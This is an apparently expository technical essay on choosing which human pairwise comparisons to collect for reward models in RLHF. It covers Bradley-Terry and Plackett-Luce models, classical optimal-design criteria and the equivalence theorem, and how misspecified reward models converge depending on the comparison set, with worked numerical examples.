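# Choosing which human comparisons to collect when the reward model may be wrong

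## From human choices to a reward model, and what can be wrong in between

A reward model is a function that gives each option a numerical score, with parameters fitted to choices people have made between such options. Its best-known use is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the training method that became famous with ChatGPT. People compare answers written by a language model, developers fit a reward model to score answers roughly as those people would, and further training pushes the language model towards answers with high scores. Researchers also fit the same kind of model to choices between robot movements and between monetary gambles.

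Human comparisons are expensive to collect. In the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2026) puts the price of a smaller contract with a data vendor at about $500,000, and expects the buyer to throw away a good part of the early batches. The buyer also has to choose which options people will compare before knowing what the reward looks like, because the comparisons are bought to learn the reward.

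### Why people compare instead of scoring

A rater may not know whether an answer deserves 7.3 or 8.1 but still be confident about which of two answers is more accurate (an example from *From Approximation to Emergence*, 2026). *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?* (Shah, Parekh and colleagues, 2014) tested this intuition with seven tasks on the crowdsourcing site Amazon Mechanical Turk. Each task went to 100 people, who were randomly assigned either to give numbers or to pick the larger of two items. The researchers then turned the numbers into orderings and counted mistakes. Comparing produced fewer mistakes and took less time in all seven tasks. For distances between cities, the error rate was 17% with comparisons and 46% with numbers. The gap was much smaller for advertising taglines, the task closest to judging a chatbot's prose. Taglines had no right answer, so the researchers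 counted disagreements between people and found 29% with comparisons and 31% with numbers.

A choice between two items carries at most one bit of information, while a score from 0 to 100 can take about a hundred values. Shah and colleagues showed that the error from comparing and the error from scoring fall at the same rate as judgments accumulate, so comparing is more accurate only when its noise is low enough. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) adds that because each label carries so little information, a reward model can easily attribute people's choices to the wrong feature.

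Comparing two answers also measures something partly different from scoring each one, rather than the same quantity with less noise. Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023), in *Peering Through Preferences*, collected both kinds of judgment on the same answers and found that they conflicted in 58% of 500 human comparisons. The 58% includes cases where one method gave a tie and the other a preference, and most conflicts were on pairs that people saw as close. They also arose partly because people attended to different qualities under each method, giving denser answers higher ratings but favoring accuracy when choosing between two.

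### Fitting a reward to choices

Fitting the reward model starts with a feature vector, a list of numbers that describes an option. For text this is usually an embedding, a numerical summary that a language model computes from the prompt and the answer. The statistical survey *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) lists embedding lengths from 768 numbers for the small version of GPT-2 to 12,288 for GPT-3. The simplest reward function multiplies each feature by a weight and adds up the results.

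The Bradley-Terry model, published in 1952, connects rewards to choices. If options A and B have rewards r(A) and r(B), the chance that a person prefers A is

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B)))).

The probability that a person chooses A over B is 50% when the rewards are equal, 73% when A's reward is higher by 1, and 95% when it is higher by 3. If the reward is a weighted sum of features, r(A) − r(B) depends only on the difference vector, which is the feature vector of A minus that of B. Maximum likelihood picks the weights that make the observed choices most probable, which is equivalent to ordinary logistic regression on the difference vectors.

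Suppose a firm scores answers on two features, the number of sources cited and the length in hundreds of words. It shows 40 people two answers of equal length, one with an extra source, and 30 choose the better-sourced one. It shows another 40 people two equally sourced answers, one of them a hundred words longer, and 24 choose the shorter. The maximum-likelihood weights make the predicted chances match the observed shares, 75% and 60%. So a source has weight ln(0.75/0.25) = 1.10, and a hundred words have weight −ln(0.60/0.40) = −0.41. The firm can now predict a choice it never asked about, between two answers where one has an extra source but is 200 words longer. The reward difference is 1.10 − 0.81 = 0.29, so about 57% of people should choose the longer answer.

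They might not, because the prediction assumes that a source is worth the same in a long answer as in a short one, and that the second hundred words annoy readers exactly as much as the first. The 80 answers provide no evidence for or against either assumption.

Only differences in reward affect the likelihood, so adding 10 to every score leaves it unchanged, and a raw score has no meaning by itself. For the same reason, if someone picked only pairs whose two options had the same length, the data would not determine the weight on length at all, however many people answered.

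With large language models, developers usually train the whole network on the comparisons, so the features change during training. Methods for choosing comparisons mostly use a simplified, local version of the reward model. Liu and colleagues note that nobody has fully studied how good that approximation is.

### Ranked lists

Annotators can also rank several answers at once. The Plackett-Luce model treats a ranking as a series of choices: the person picks the best answer, then the best of those remaining, and so on. At each step, the probability of picking an answer is exp(its reward) divided by the sum of exp(reward) over all the answers not yet picked. The probability of the whole ranking is the product of these probabilities. With two answers, this is the Bradley-Terry formula.

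In the firm's example, the exponentials of the rewards are 1 for a plain answer, 3 for one with an extra source, and 1.33 for one with an extra source and 200 extra words. The short sourced answer ranks first with probability 3/5.33, or 56%. The long sourced answer then ranks above the plain one with probability 1.33/2.33, or 57%. The probability of ranking the short sourced answer first, the long sourced one second and the plain one last is therefore 32%.

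Rankings yield more judgments for each prompt an annotator reads. For InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model trained with human feedback, annotators ranked between four and nine answers per prompt. Nine answers give 36 pairs, but these pairs are not independent evidence. Lambert recounts that the reward model overfitted when pairs from the same prompt were shuffled into the data as if they were unrelated, so the developers weighted them as a group. The ranking model also assumes that people choose the best answer first and work down. If someone instead eliminates the worst answer first and works up, the probabilities are different.

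### What may be wrong

A model of human choices is misspecified when no setting of its parameters reproduces how people really choose. The error can be in the form of the reward, the choice rule, or the assumption that everyone shares one reward. Collecting more answers does not correct it. The estimates converge to a best-fitting reward, which can depend on which comparisons people saw.

A reward model can be wrong because its form is too simple. If a model of coffee preferences puts a single weight on spoonfuls of sugar, more sugar must always be better or always be worse. It lacks the curvature to represent someone who likes one spoonful better than none but finds six undrinkable. If sugar improves an espresso and ruins a latte, the model also needs an interaction, and if the milk has gone off but the data record only sugar and strength, it is missing a feature. *Characterizing the robustness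 of Bayesian adaptive experimental designs to active learning bias* (2022) contains a laboratory example of the same problem. The fitted model comes from expected utility theory, in which people weight each payoff by its probability, while the choices come from cumulative prospect theory, in which people distort the probabilities and judge gains and losses from a reference point. A large neural network can fit almost any reward, but it can learn a curve or an interaction only where the comparison set contains choices that reveal it.

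The Bradley-Terry choice rule can be wrong even when people have exactly the reward that the model describes. A shopper might always choose the cheaper of two identical fridges when the prices differ by £100, but choose almost at random between two phone contracts with a dozen conditions each, one of them £100 cheaper over the year. The reward difference is the same in both cases, but the choice between contracts is noisier. A common fix multiplies the reward difference by a reliability parameter for each annotator, but Liu and colleagues point out that one number per person is too rigid, since the same annotator may be reliable on some kinds of prompt and unreliable on others.

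Noise only pulls choice probabilities towards 50%, while a bias consistently favours certain answers. Lambert lists several biases in preference data for language models: too much weight on an answer's opening words, and a preference for longer answers and answers that flatter the user. Comparisons alone cannot distinguish such a bias from a real preference. If each extra word shifts people's choices towards an answer by a fixed amount, the fitted reward model gives length a positive weight, whether people value long answers or merely mistake them for thorough ones.

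*Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) reports that incorrect assumptions about human decision-making can worsen the inferred reward, but that modelling human irrationality in detail can make the reward harder to learn. The 2023 survey of the field mentions a case in which a wrong assumption about what people meant by their feedback led to better inference than the right one. A more realistic choice rule therefore does not necessarily produce a better reward model, particularly when there is little data.

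The last assumption, made when everyone's answers are pooled, is that people share one reward. Suppose half of a group loves chilli and the other half hates it, each with a reward difference of 2 between a hot dish and a mild one. The lovers pick the hot dish 88% of the time and the haters 12%. Together they pick it 50% of the time, so the fitted weight on chilli is zero and the reward model describes people who are indifferent to chilli, although nobody in the group is. *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features* (2025) describes a single reward for the whole population as the usual practice. It proposes giving each user personal weights on a shared set of features, and these weights can be learned from a few of that user's examples. Even then, someone has to decide whether the model should estimate the reward of the average person, a subgroup or each individual.

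It is hard to tell from agreement rates which of these faults is present. Bansal and colleagues compared a fourth annotator's choices with the verdict of three others and found 62.7% agreement, giving half credit where only one side called a tie. *Open Problems* cites rates from 63% to 77%, and a study that found distinct clusters of human feedback. A rate near 63% could result from careless annotators, real differences in taste, or pairs too close for agreement to be expected. How close the pairs are depends on whoever selected them.

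### The designs, and the question they answer

The comparison set is the collection of pairs or ranked lists that people judge. A design is the rule for choosing that set, or the distribution that results from the rule. Evaluating a design also requires a target distribution, which is the options or pairs on which the reward model will have to be accurate once it is in use. In the gambling study, the target is explicitly all 200 questions in the pool, weighted equally, and the fitted model has to predict the responses to them.

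Training against the reward model changes the answers that the language model writes, so the answers it matters most to score correctly may be rare or absent in the comparison set. Liu and colleagues stress that good accuracy on the original distribution does not guarantee good accuracy on the shifted one. *From Approximation to Emergence* also warns that if every rejected answer is obviously bad, the data may teach format or a crude habit of refusal but not subtle truthfulness, which a reward model needs once all the candidates are decent.

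Five kinds of design recur in the literature.

- A random design draws pairs from the available pool by chance, usually with equal probability. It needs no model of the reward, and *Optimal Design for Human Preference Elicitation* (2024) calls it competitive in practice where the feature vectors already cover the space almost evenly.
- A D-optimal design maximises the determinant of the Fisher information matrix, a measure of how tightly a design pins down the parameters if the model is right. *Efficient Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) defines it as a distribution over feature vectors, which a buyer with a budget of n questions has to turn into whole numbers of repetitions.
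- A space-filling design spreads its points evenly over the space of options, without using a model of the reward. The aim is to leave no large region in which the reward could do something unexpected and nobody would have asked.
- Active selection chooses each new comparison in the light of the answers so far. A typical rule asks next about the pair whose outcome is least certain under the current estimates.
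- A model-robust design does acceptably under every model in a stated set, for instance all rewards that stay within a given distance of a weighted sum. The designer has to write that set down, and the protection extends no further than the set.

Well-chosen comparisons could save 80% of the annotation cost, according to Stanford's course *Machine Learning from Human Preferences*, though its slides do not tie the figure to a particular experiment. Such savings usually come from relying on an assumed model to decide which questions to ask. The firm in the example with sources and word counts could use its next thousand comparisons to estimate the weights 1.10 and −0.41 more precisely. It could also use some of them to test whether a fifth source is worth as much as the first, whether sources count for less in a long answer, and whether its readers agree with one another. Its budget is fixed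 and its model may be wrong, so it has to choose which of these comparisons to collect.

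## Theory when the model is right: classical optimal designs

Classical optimal design assumes the model is right, meaning that the reward is a weighted sum of features and people choose by the Bradley-Terry formula. The weights are then the only unknowns, so a designer can calculate, before collecting any answers, how precisely a set of comparisons will determine them.

### The information in one comparison

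Write z for the difference vector of a pair and θ for the weights, so that θᵀz is the difference in reward. The chance that a person prefers the first option is p = 1 / (1 + exp(−θᵀz)). Let y be 1 if the person picks that option and 0 otherwise. The log-likelihood of the answer is y log p + (1 − y) log(1 − p). Differentiating it once with respect to the weights gives (y − p)z, and differentiating again gives −p(1 − p)zzᵀ. Here zzᵀ is the outer product, a square table that holds every entry of z multiplied by every other. The Fisher information is the second derivative with its sign reversed:

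I(z) = p(1 − p) zzᵀ.

The Fisher information measures how quickly the likelihood falls as the weights move away from their best-fitting values. It doesn't depend on the answer y, so it can be calculated before the survey. Information from independent answers adds up, and the inverse of the total approximates the covariance matrix of the estimated weights.

In the firm's survey, 75% of 40 people preferred the extra source, and 40% of another 40 preferred the extra hundred words. The information is 40 × 0.75 × 0.25 = 7.5 for the weight on sources and 40 × 0.4 × 0.6 = 9.6 for the weight on length. The standard errors are the inverse square roots of these numbers, 0.37 and 0.32. So the estimated weight on sources, 1.10, is clearly positive, but the true weight on length, estimated at −0.41, could easily be zero.

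How much the firm learns from a comparison depends on how far apart the two options are. The factor p(1 − p) is largest for a tie, while zzᵀ grows with the square of the distance between the options. Two identical options produce a tie but give no information, because z is zero. With a weight of 1.10 on sources, an answer about a pair one source apart gives 0.19 units of information, two apart gives 0.36, and three apart gives 0.31. A pair six apart gives only 0.05, because almost everyone picks the option with more sources.

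With a single feature, the information is proportional to Δ²p(1 − p), where Δ is the reward difference. This is largest when Δ tanh(Δ/2) = 2, or Δ ≈ 2.4, where the preferred option wins about 92% of the time. The most informative question therefore has a fairly predictable answer, contrary to the common intuition that the best question is the one whose answer is hardest to predict.

### Scoring a whole design

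With several features, one design may give a more precise estimate of the weight on sources and another a more precise estimate of the weight on length. To choose between them, the designer has to reduce the information matrix to a single number, and four criteria for doing this are common.

- D-optimality maximises the determinant. The weights that fit the data reasonably well form an ellipsoid, whose volume is proportional to one over the square root of the determinant.
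- A-optimality minimises the trace of the inverse matrix, which is the sum of the variances of the estimated weights.
- E-optimality maximises the smallest eigenvalue, so that the worst-estimated combination of weights is as precise as possible.
- G-optimality minimises the largest prediction variance over all the pairs in the pool, measured for each pair relative to the noise in a single answer.

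Suppose the firm has 80 questions to divide between pairs that differ by one source and pairs that differ by a hundred words. The D-optimal split is 40 and 40, the A-optimal split is 42 and 38, and the E-optimal split is 45 and 35, so the three designs hardly differ. If the firm measured length in words instead of hundreds of words, the D-optimal split would stay the same, but the A-optimal design would assign 79 questions to sources and one to length. The weight per word is a hundred times smaller than the weight per hundred words, so its variance contributes almost nothing to the sum of variances that A-optimality minimizes.

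The coordinates of an embedding have no natural units, which is a practical reason to prefer D-optimality, since the D-optimal design doesn't depend on how they are scaled. Liu, Shi and Sun (2024) give another reason in *Dual Active Learning for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. The determinant increases with information in every direction, and a reward model that is poorly estimated in even one direction can rank answers incorrectly. However, D-, A- and E-optimality don't take the target distribution into account. G-optimality is based on the variance of predictions, but only for pairs in the pool.

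### The equivalence theorem, and how to build a design

Jack Kiefer and Jacob Wolfowitz proved in 1960 that D-optimality and G-optimality lead to the same design, provided that a design is a distribution over pairs and need not come out in whole questions. To apply this to comparisons, multiply each difference vector by the square root of p(1 − p) and call the result x. A design π gives each pair a share π(x) of the questions, and its information matrix per question is V = Σ π(x) xxᵀ. Now give each pair the score xᵀV⁻¹x. With d features, the following statements are equivalent:

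1. π maximises the determinant of V.
2. π minimises the largest score in the pool.
3. The largest score in the pool is exactly d.

The proof uses two facts. First, the average score under the design is always d, so the largest score is at least d. Second, a pair's score is the rate at which log det V rises as the pair receives more weight. When the determinant is at its maximum, moving questions to another pair cannot increase it, so no pair can score above d.

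The theorem lets the designer check a finished design by looking for a pair that scores above d. Geometrically, the D-optimal design corresponds to the smallest ellipsoid centered at the origin that contains every vector in the pool, and it uses only pairs whose vectors lie on the ellipsoid's surface. *Optimal Design for Human Preference Elicitation* adds that some optimal design uses at most d(d + 1)/2 distinct questions. With 100 features, that limit is 5,050 questions, even if the pool contains millions.

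The Frank-Wolfe algorithm uses the theorem to find a near-optimal design. It starts from any design with an invertible V, computes every pair's score, and moves a fraction of the weight to the pair with the highest score. If that score is g, the best fraction to move is (g − d) / (d(g − 1)). The algorithm repeats these steps until the highest score is close enough to d.

Suppose the firm's pool also contains trade-off pairs, in which one answer has an extra source but is 200 words longer. The firm begins with half its questions on source pairs and half on length pairs. Both kinds score 2, but the trade-off pairs score 10.8, well above the number of features, which is two, so the design is far from optimal. The algorithm's first step moves 45% of the questions to trade-off pairs. It eventually converges to half source pairs, half trade-off pairs and no length pairs. The determinant is then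 4.1 times its starting value, and the original design would need about twice as many answers to reach the same determinant.

A greedy algorithm instead adds one pair at a time. If H is the information matrix for the pairs chosen so far, adding a pair x multiplies the determinant of H by 1 + xᵀH⁻¹x, so each step only has to find the pair with the largest xᵀH⁻¹x. Liu and colleagues use this method. *Optimal Design for Reward Modeling in RLHF* (Scheid, Boursier and colleagues, 2024) uses Frank-Wolfe.

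### Why near-ties become useful

The trade-off pairs are close to a tie, with 57% of people preferring the longer answer. They are informative because the two answers differ a lot, but the differences nearly cancel out. Each comparison gives 0.98 units of information about the weight on length, four times as much as a comparison between answers a hundred words apart. The design still includes the source pairs because a trade-off pair cannot separate the two weights on its own.

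The advantage of near-ties grows with the number of features. Suppose options can differ freely in one direction that changes the reward, and up to some limit in d − 1 directions that leave it unchanged. In the D-optimal design, every pair differs by the full limit in each neutral direction, and its reward difference Δ satisfies Δ tanh(Δ/2) = 2/d. With one feature, this gives the 92% rule. The preferred option should win 82% of the time with two features, 66% with ten and 55% with a hundred. The rate falls because a lopsided comparison helps to measure only the direction that changes the reward, while all the others are measured more precisely when p(1 − p) is close to its maximum, at p = 1/2.

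So a rule that selects only for close calls is incomplete. Two nearly identical paragraphs are a close call, but comparing them provides little information because the difference vector between them is almost zero. Scheid and colleagues similarly point out that comparing the two best answers in a pool has little value if both lie in the same region of the embedding space.

### The best questions depend on the weights

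All of these calculations used the weights 1.10 and −0.41, but the firm is running the survey to find those weights. There are three common ways to handle this problem.

The simplest approach is to guess the weights, most commonly by assuming that people are indifferent between all the options. Then p(1 − p) is 1/4 for every pair and doesn't affect which design is best, so the designer maximises the determinant of Σ zzᵀ. *Optimal Design for Human Preference Elicitation* and Scheid and colleagues both use this matrix, so they can choose every question in advance. Liu and colleagues object that such a design is not guaranteed to be optimal, because it leaves out the part of the information that depends on the weights.

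A design that assumes indifference can need many more answers than the true optimum when preferences are strong. If no two rewards in the pool differ by more than 2, p(1 − p) stays between 0.105 and 0.25, and the design needs at most 2.4 times as many answers. If rewards can differ by 5, that bound rises to 38 times. For example, if the only feature is the number of sources and the available pairs differ by one to six sources, a designer who assumes indifference always picks pairs six sources apart, because their difference vector is the largest. If each source actually adds 1.10 to the reward, those pairs are the least informative of the six options.

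A designer can also put a prior distribution on the weights and average over it. *Dynamic Question Design for Efficient Estimation of Aggregate Human Preferences* (Fukuda and Inoue, 2026) does this for a survey about n products, where the unknowns are the shares of the population that would choose each product. Each question shows a few of the products and asks people to pick one. The method scores a question by its expected information gain, which is the current uncertainty about the answer minus the uncertainty that would remain if the shares were known. A question scores well if the designer cannot predict the answer now but could if they knew the shares, and badly if people would answer at random anyway.

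People may skip a long menu, so Fukuda and Inoue multiply each menu's gain by the estimated chance of a reply. Scoring every possible menu would take too long, so they group the menus by size, test one from each group, and spend most of the remaining search on the group whose test menu scored highest. They derive the probability that this search finds the best menu, assuming that scores follow a Gumbel distribution with a higher centre in the group that contains it. With 1,000 menus in ten groups, a centre two scale units higher in that group, and one search step in five outside the favoured group, their formula gives a 35% chance of success after 100 evaluations, against 10% for random search.

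They also prove a lower bound on the average squared error of the estimated shares. The bound is inversely proportional to the number of answers, but it is very loose. For ten products, 1,000 answers and a minimum share of 1%, it is at most about 2 × 10⁻⁷, whereas asking 1,000 people to choose among all ten products would give an error of about 9 × 10⁻⁴ if the products were equally popular. The bound is therefore little help in judging whether a particular questionnaire is close to the best possible.

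### Updating as the answers arrive

Sequential designs estimate the weights, choose the next question as if the estimate were correct, and estimate again. The dual design of Liu and colleagues chooses the annotator as well as the pair. It gives each annotator a separate reliability multiplier β for each subject, such as law or music, so the information from one answer is β²p(1 − p)zzᵀ. At each step the algorithm computes this for every combination of pair and annotator, picks the combination that raises the determinant most, collects the answer and refits the weights.

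Liu and colleagues prove that the most reliable annotator is not always the most informative. When two options differ in reward by 3, an annotator with reliability β = 1 picks the better one 95% of the time, and one with β = 2 picks it 99.8% of the time. The less reliable annotator's answer is 4.6 times as informative, because occasional mistakes indicate how large the difference is. When the difference is only 0.2, the more reliable annotator's answer is almost four times as informative. Choosing annotators this way requires knowing each one's β, which the theory assumes. In practice, Liu and colleagues suggest estimating it from past answers.

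A sequential method has no estimate to guide its first questions, so Liu and colleagues recommend drawing them from diverse clusters of prompts. Scheid and colleagues think that waiting for each answer before choosing the next question is unrealistic with human labellers, and suggest updating after each batch. Liu and colleagues also use batches in their experiments, taking the pairs with the highest scores in each round. Such a batch may contain near-duplicates, because similar pairs have similar scores.

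### Options described by binary attributes

The assumption of indifference is most useful when a designer builds the options from a list of attributes, as in market research. *Optimal Designs for Second-Order Interactions in Paired Comparison Experiments with Binary Attributes* (Nyarko and Schwabe, 2018) works out how many attributes the two options in a pair should differ in when each attribute has two levels, coded as +1 and −1.

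A flat may have a balcony, a lift, parking and a garden. If its value is just the sum of a separate value for each attribute, called a main effect, the best pairs to compare differ in all four. A pair that differs in m of the K attributes gives, on average, information of 4m/K about each main effect. For example, comparing a flat that has only a balcony and a lift with one that has only parking and a garden gives information about all four effects at once.

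Two attributes interact if, for instance, a balcony is worth more in a building with a lift. The model represents this two-way interaction by the product of the two attributes' codes. Reversing both codes leaves the product unchanged, so comparing two opposite flats gives no information about any two-way interaction, however many people judge the pair. A designer who assumes there are no interactions will therefore choose, as optimal, a set of comparisons that cannot detect a two-way interaction. When two flats differ in m of their K attributes, the average information about a two-way interaction is 8m(K − m) / (K(K − 1)), which is highest when they differ in about half of their attributes.

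The product behind a three-way interaction changes sign if one or all three of its attributes change, but not if two do. With four or more attributes, the best pairs for estimating these interactions again differ in every attribute. The D-optimal design for estimating main effects, two-way and three-way interactions together mixes pairs that differ in every attribute with pairs that differ in only some. With four attributes, 14% of the pairs should differ in all four and 86% in two. With ten attributes, 46% should differ in all ten and 54% in four.

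Nyarko and Schwabe check these mixtures with the equivalence theorem. In the four-attribute design, pairs that differ in two or four attributes score 14, the number of parameters. Pairs that differ in one or three attributes score 87.5% of that, so adding them would not help.

### Ranked lists

When people rank K options, the ranking depends on the difference vector of every pair in the list. *Optimal Design for Human Preference Elicitation* collects these K(K − 1)/2 vectors as the columns of a matrix A for each list. The design matrix becomes V = Σ π(A)AAᵀ, and the score of a list is the trace of AᵀV⁻¹A, which is the sum of its pairs' scores. The paper proves that the equivalence theorem still holds, so the design that maximises det V also minimises the largest list score, and the minimum is d.

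The resulting procedure finds the optimal distribution over lists, draws lists from it, has people rank the items in each list, and fits the Plackett-Luce model to the rankings. Unlike choosing pairs one at a time, choosing a list may bring in several useless pairs along with a useful one.

The exact information in a ranking depends on the unknown weights, so the paper replaces it with a lower bound that depends only on the difference vectors. This again amounts to the indifference guess. The paper also tests a more adaptive version on pairs, which is harder to implement and performs no better.

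If K options are about equally good, a Plackett-Luce ranking of them carries as much information as 2(K − H) separate pairwise comparisons, where H = 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/K. A ranking of nine answers therefore carries as much information as about 12 separate comparisons, even though it orders 36 pairs.

Developers often split a ranking into pairs and fit the Bradley-Terry model to them. Under the Plackett-Luce model, this gives consistent estimates if they use every pair with equal weight, because the chance that A ranks above B follows the Bradley-Terry formula whatever else is in the list. But the usual standard errors are too small, because they are calculated as if the pairs were independent. Comparing the winner of each round with every option not yet ranked also gives consistent estimates.

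Keeping only the pairs that are neighbours in each ranking gives a biased estimate, and collecting more rankings does not correct it. The firm has three answers: the short sourced one, the long sourced one and the plain one. The short sourced answer finishes above the plain one in 75% of all rankings, but in only 69% of those where the two are neighbours, because its most decisive wins tend to have the third answer in between. A developer who kept only neighbours would therefore underestimate the value of a source.

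Splitting rankings into all pairs, rather than fitting them whole, can keep the estimate consistent even when the Plackett-Luce model is wrong. This happens if people rank from worst to best, eliminating an option at each step with probability proportional to exp(−reward), because every pair still follows the Bradley-Terry formula.

### What the theorems guarantee

The main results bound different quantities. All of them assume that the reward is linear in known, fixed features.

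| Source | Guarantee | Further assumptions |
|---|---|---|
| *Optimal Design for Human Preference Elicitation* | After n rankings, the squared error in reward differences, summed over the worst list, is at most of order K⁶d²/n | Plackett-Luce rankings; feature vectors and weights no longer than 1; weights that sum to zero; question counts that come out whole |
| Scheid and colleagues | After T comparisons, the answer that the fitted reward ranks first falls short of the best by at most about d/√T on any prompt in the pool, up to logarithmic terms | Bradley-Terry choices; feature vectors and weights no longer than 1; a pool fixed in advance; at least d² comparisons |
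| Liu and colleagues | The estimates become as precise as if the designer had known the weights and used the D-optimal design from the start | Bradley-Terry choices with known annotator reliabilities; bounded features, weights and reliabilities; weights that the comparisons can identify; an invertible information matrix at the optimum |

For pairs, the error bounds in the first two rows both scale as d/√n, so twice as many features require four times as many answers for the same error bound. Random selection does not guarantee this scaling for every pool. If only one question in a thousand involves a particular feature, only about one in a thousand randomly selected questions will involve it, whereas the optimal design gives that feature a fixed share of the answers however large the pool is.

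The factor K⁶ probably comes from the method of proof, since the paper warns that the result it borrows may not be tight in K. The factor suggests that longer lists are worse, which conflicts with the calculation that they carry more information. The bound therefore does not help in choosing the length of a list. The paper also notes that a D-optimal design may not be the best one when the goal is to get the order right rather than the rewards. Ordering depends on the small gaps between rewards, which the design does not use.

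Scheid and colleagues also prove that, with at least 16 features, for every method there is some pool and some weights for which the shortfall is at least a constant times d/√T. This makes their design optimal in the worst case, up to constants and logarithms. But the constants are so large that, with 100 features, the upper bound on the expected shortfall does not drop below 2, the largest value their assumptions allow, until there are more than 30 million comparisons. The theorem therefore describes how the error shrinks, but a buyer cannot use it to decide how many labels to order.

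The fixed pool is essential because, as Scheid and colleagues show, no method can guarantee convergence if prompts arrive one at a time and nothing connects later prompts to earlier ones. Liu and colleagues criticise a different assumption, that the weights sum to zero, because it does not always make the weights identifiable. A feature that describes only the prompt has the same value for both answers, so no comparison can reveal its weight, whatever the weights sum to.

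Liu and colleagues also study how to choose answers using the estimated reward model. Choosing the answer with the highest estimated reward can leave a shortfall in reward that does not disappear as the estimates improve, because the comparisons may barely cover the answers this rule favours. They instead maximise the lowest reward consistent with the data, and prove that the shortfall then falls roughly as 1/√T. Their bound also depends on how well the comparisons cover the answers that the best policy would give. D-optimality does not optimise this coverage directly, though Liu and colleagues say that maximising the determinant typically reduces the shortfall.

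### When there are few answers

Fisher information describes precision in large samples. In a small survey, the maximum-likelihood estimate may not exist. If all ten respondents prefer the answer with more sources, the likelihood keeps rising as the weight on sources goes to infinity. Li and Xu (2026) point out in *Error Bounds for Statistical Estimators in BTL Model* that the estimate can fail to exist even when the information matrix is invertible.

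The most informative question can be riskier because people are more likely to answer it unanimously. A pair two sources apart carries nearly twice as much information as a pair one source apart, but 90% of people choose the same way. Ten people will all agree 35% of the time, compared with 6% for the pair one source apart. The usual remedy for unanimous answers is to add a penalty on large weights, but Li and Xu observe that the size of the estimate then depends mainly on the penalty rather than the answers.

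A finite and unique estimate exists with high probability once the number of answers exceeds a threshold that depends on the design. The estimate's error has three parts: a random part, a bias that arises because the model is nonlinear, and a remainder. Above a second threshold, the random part dominates and the estimate comes within constant and logarithmic factors of the best possible accuracy. This second threshold depends on the effective rank of the inverse information matrix, rather than on the information matrix's smallest eigenvalue as in earlier work, so one poorly measured direction does not by itself inflate the number of answers required.

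Their results apply to any fixed list of pairs that identifies the weights. The options do not all have to be linked by a chain of comparisons, as they would have to be if each had its own unrelated score. With two features, comparing (0, 0) with (1, 1) and (0, 1) with (1, 0) determines both weights, although nobody compares an option in one pair with an option in the other. The results still require independent answers, a limit on how lopsided the choices can be, and a Bradley-Terry model that is exactly right. Li and Xu do not address how to test that last assumption, but note that a test would need reliable estimates of the choice probabilities, which a survey cannot provide if each question is asked only once.

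## Theory when the model is wrong: the comparisons decide which reward is learned

When the reward model is misspecified, the choice of comparisons affects which reward is learned as well as how precisely it is estimated. Two teams could question the same population and fit the same model to unlimited answers, yet learn different rewards because they asked about different pairs.

### What a wrong model converges to

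For each pair, let s be the share of people who would choose the first option, and p the share that the model predicts. The Kullback-Leibler divergence measures the gap between them:

KL(s ‖ p) = s ln(s/p) + (1 − s) ln((1 − s)/(1 − p)).

It is zero when the prediction is exact and positive otherwise. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, prove that fitting a Bradley-Terry model minimises the average of this divergence, where each pair counts in proportion to how often it appears in the comparison set. With unlimited answers from a design π, the weights therefore converge to

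θ(π) = the θ that minimises Σ π(pair) KL(s(pair) ‖ p_θ(pair)).

These weights define the best-fitting reward. If some θ makes every term zero, it minimizes the sum for every π. Otherwise, the best-fitting θ trades off errors across pairs, and π sets how much each pair's error counts. Collecting more answers with the same design brings the estimate closer to that θ, whose predictions may be far from how people choose.

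Pukdee and colleagues checked this on a synthetic problem with 16 items. They built two sets of choice probabilities that have the same best-fitting reward, but only the first follows the Bradley-Terry model. As the number of comparisons rose from 128 to 131,072, the average error in the predicted probabilities fell from 6.9 to 2.8 percentage points for the first set, but only from 10.2 to 6.6 for the second. The fitted reward converged about equally well in both cases, but the reward it converged to cannot reproduce the second set of choice probabilities.

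Setting the derivative of the sum to zero gives Σ π(pair)(s − p)z = 0, where z is the difference vector. If every option has its own free reward, this means each option's predicted win rate, averaged over the opponents it was compared with, equals its actual win rate. Ten options have ten rewards but 45 pairs, so the model can match all ten averages and still get individual pairs wrong. Changing the mix of opponents changes the averages the model must match.

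*Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) proves that if no Bradley-Terry reward captures the preferences exactly, the best-fitting reward depends on the distribution from which the options are drawn. *Simultaneous Reward Distillation and Preference Learning* (2024) proves a similar result by constructing a second distribution with a different best-fitting reward. Such a distribution always exists, but some changes to which comparisons are collected do not change the best-fitting reward.

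### A straight line fitted to a curved reward

Suppose x is the length of an answer, from 0 for the shortest to 1 for the longest, and the true reward is 3x − 2.5x². The reward rises to 0.9 at x = 0.6 and then falls to 0.5 at x = 1. The reward model is a straight line, wx.

We fit the line by least squares, as if people reported the size of each reward difference, because this keeps the arithmetic short. Logistic regression on their choices gives the same slopes to within about 0.02. The true reward difference between x and x′ is (x − x′)(3 − 2.5(x + x′)), so a single pair implies a slope of 3 − 2.5(x + x′), which depends only on the pair's midpoint. Least squares averages these slopes, weighting each by the squared distance between the two options.

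| Pairs in the comparison set | Fitted slope | Typical error on those pairs | Typical error on pairs from the whole range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform from 0 to 0.5 | 1.75 | 0.07 | 0.57 |
| Uniform from 0.5 to 1 | −0.75 | 0.07 | 0.57 |
| Uniform from 0 to 1 | 0.50 | 0.26 | 0.26 |
| Only 0 with 1 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.26 |

The errors are root-mean-square errors in the reward difference. A developer who tested either of the first two models on fresh pairs from its own range would think it was accurate, because the first orders all such pairs correctly and the second orders 92% correctly. But on pairs from the whole range, the first gets 68% right and the second 32%. Both have larger errors there than a reward model that gives every answer the same score, whose typical error is 0.33.

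Pairs from the whole range give the best line for that range, but they don't fix the reward model, which can still only fit a line. That line favours the longest answer, so a language model trained to maximise it would end up at x = 1, with a true reward of 0.5, when 0.9 was available.

But it has made the misfit visible. The line predicts that 56% of people will prefer the longest answer to one half as long, but only 41% do. About a hundred judgments of that pair would reveal the problem. The developer could then add an x² term and refit the model to the comparisons already collected.

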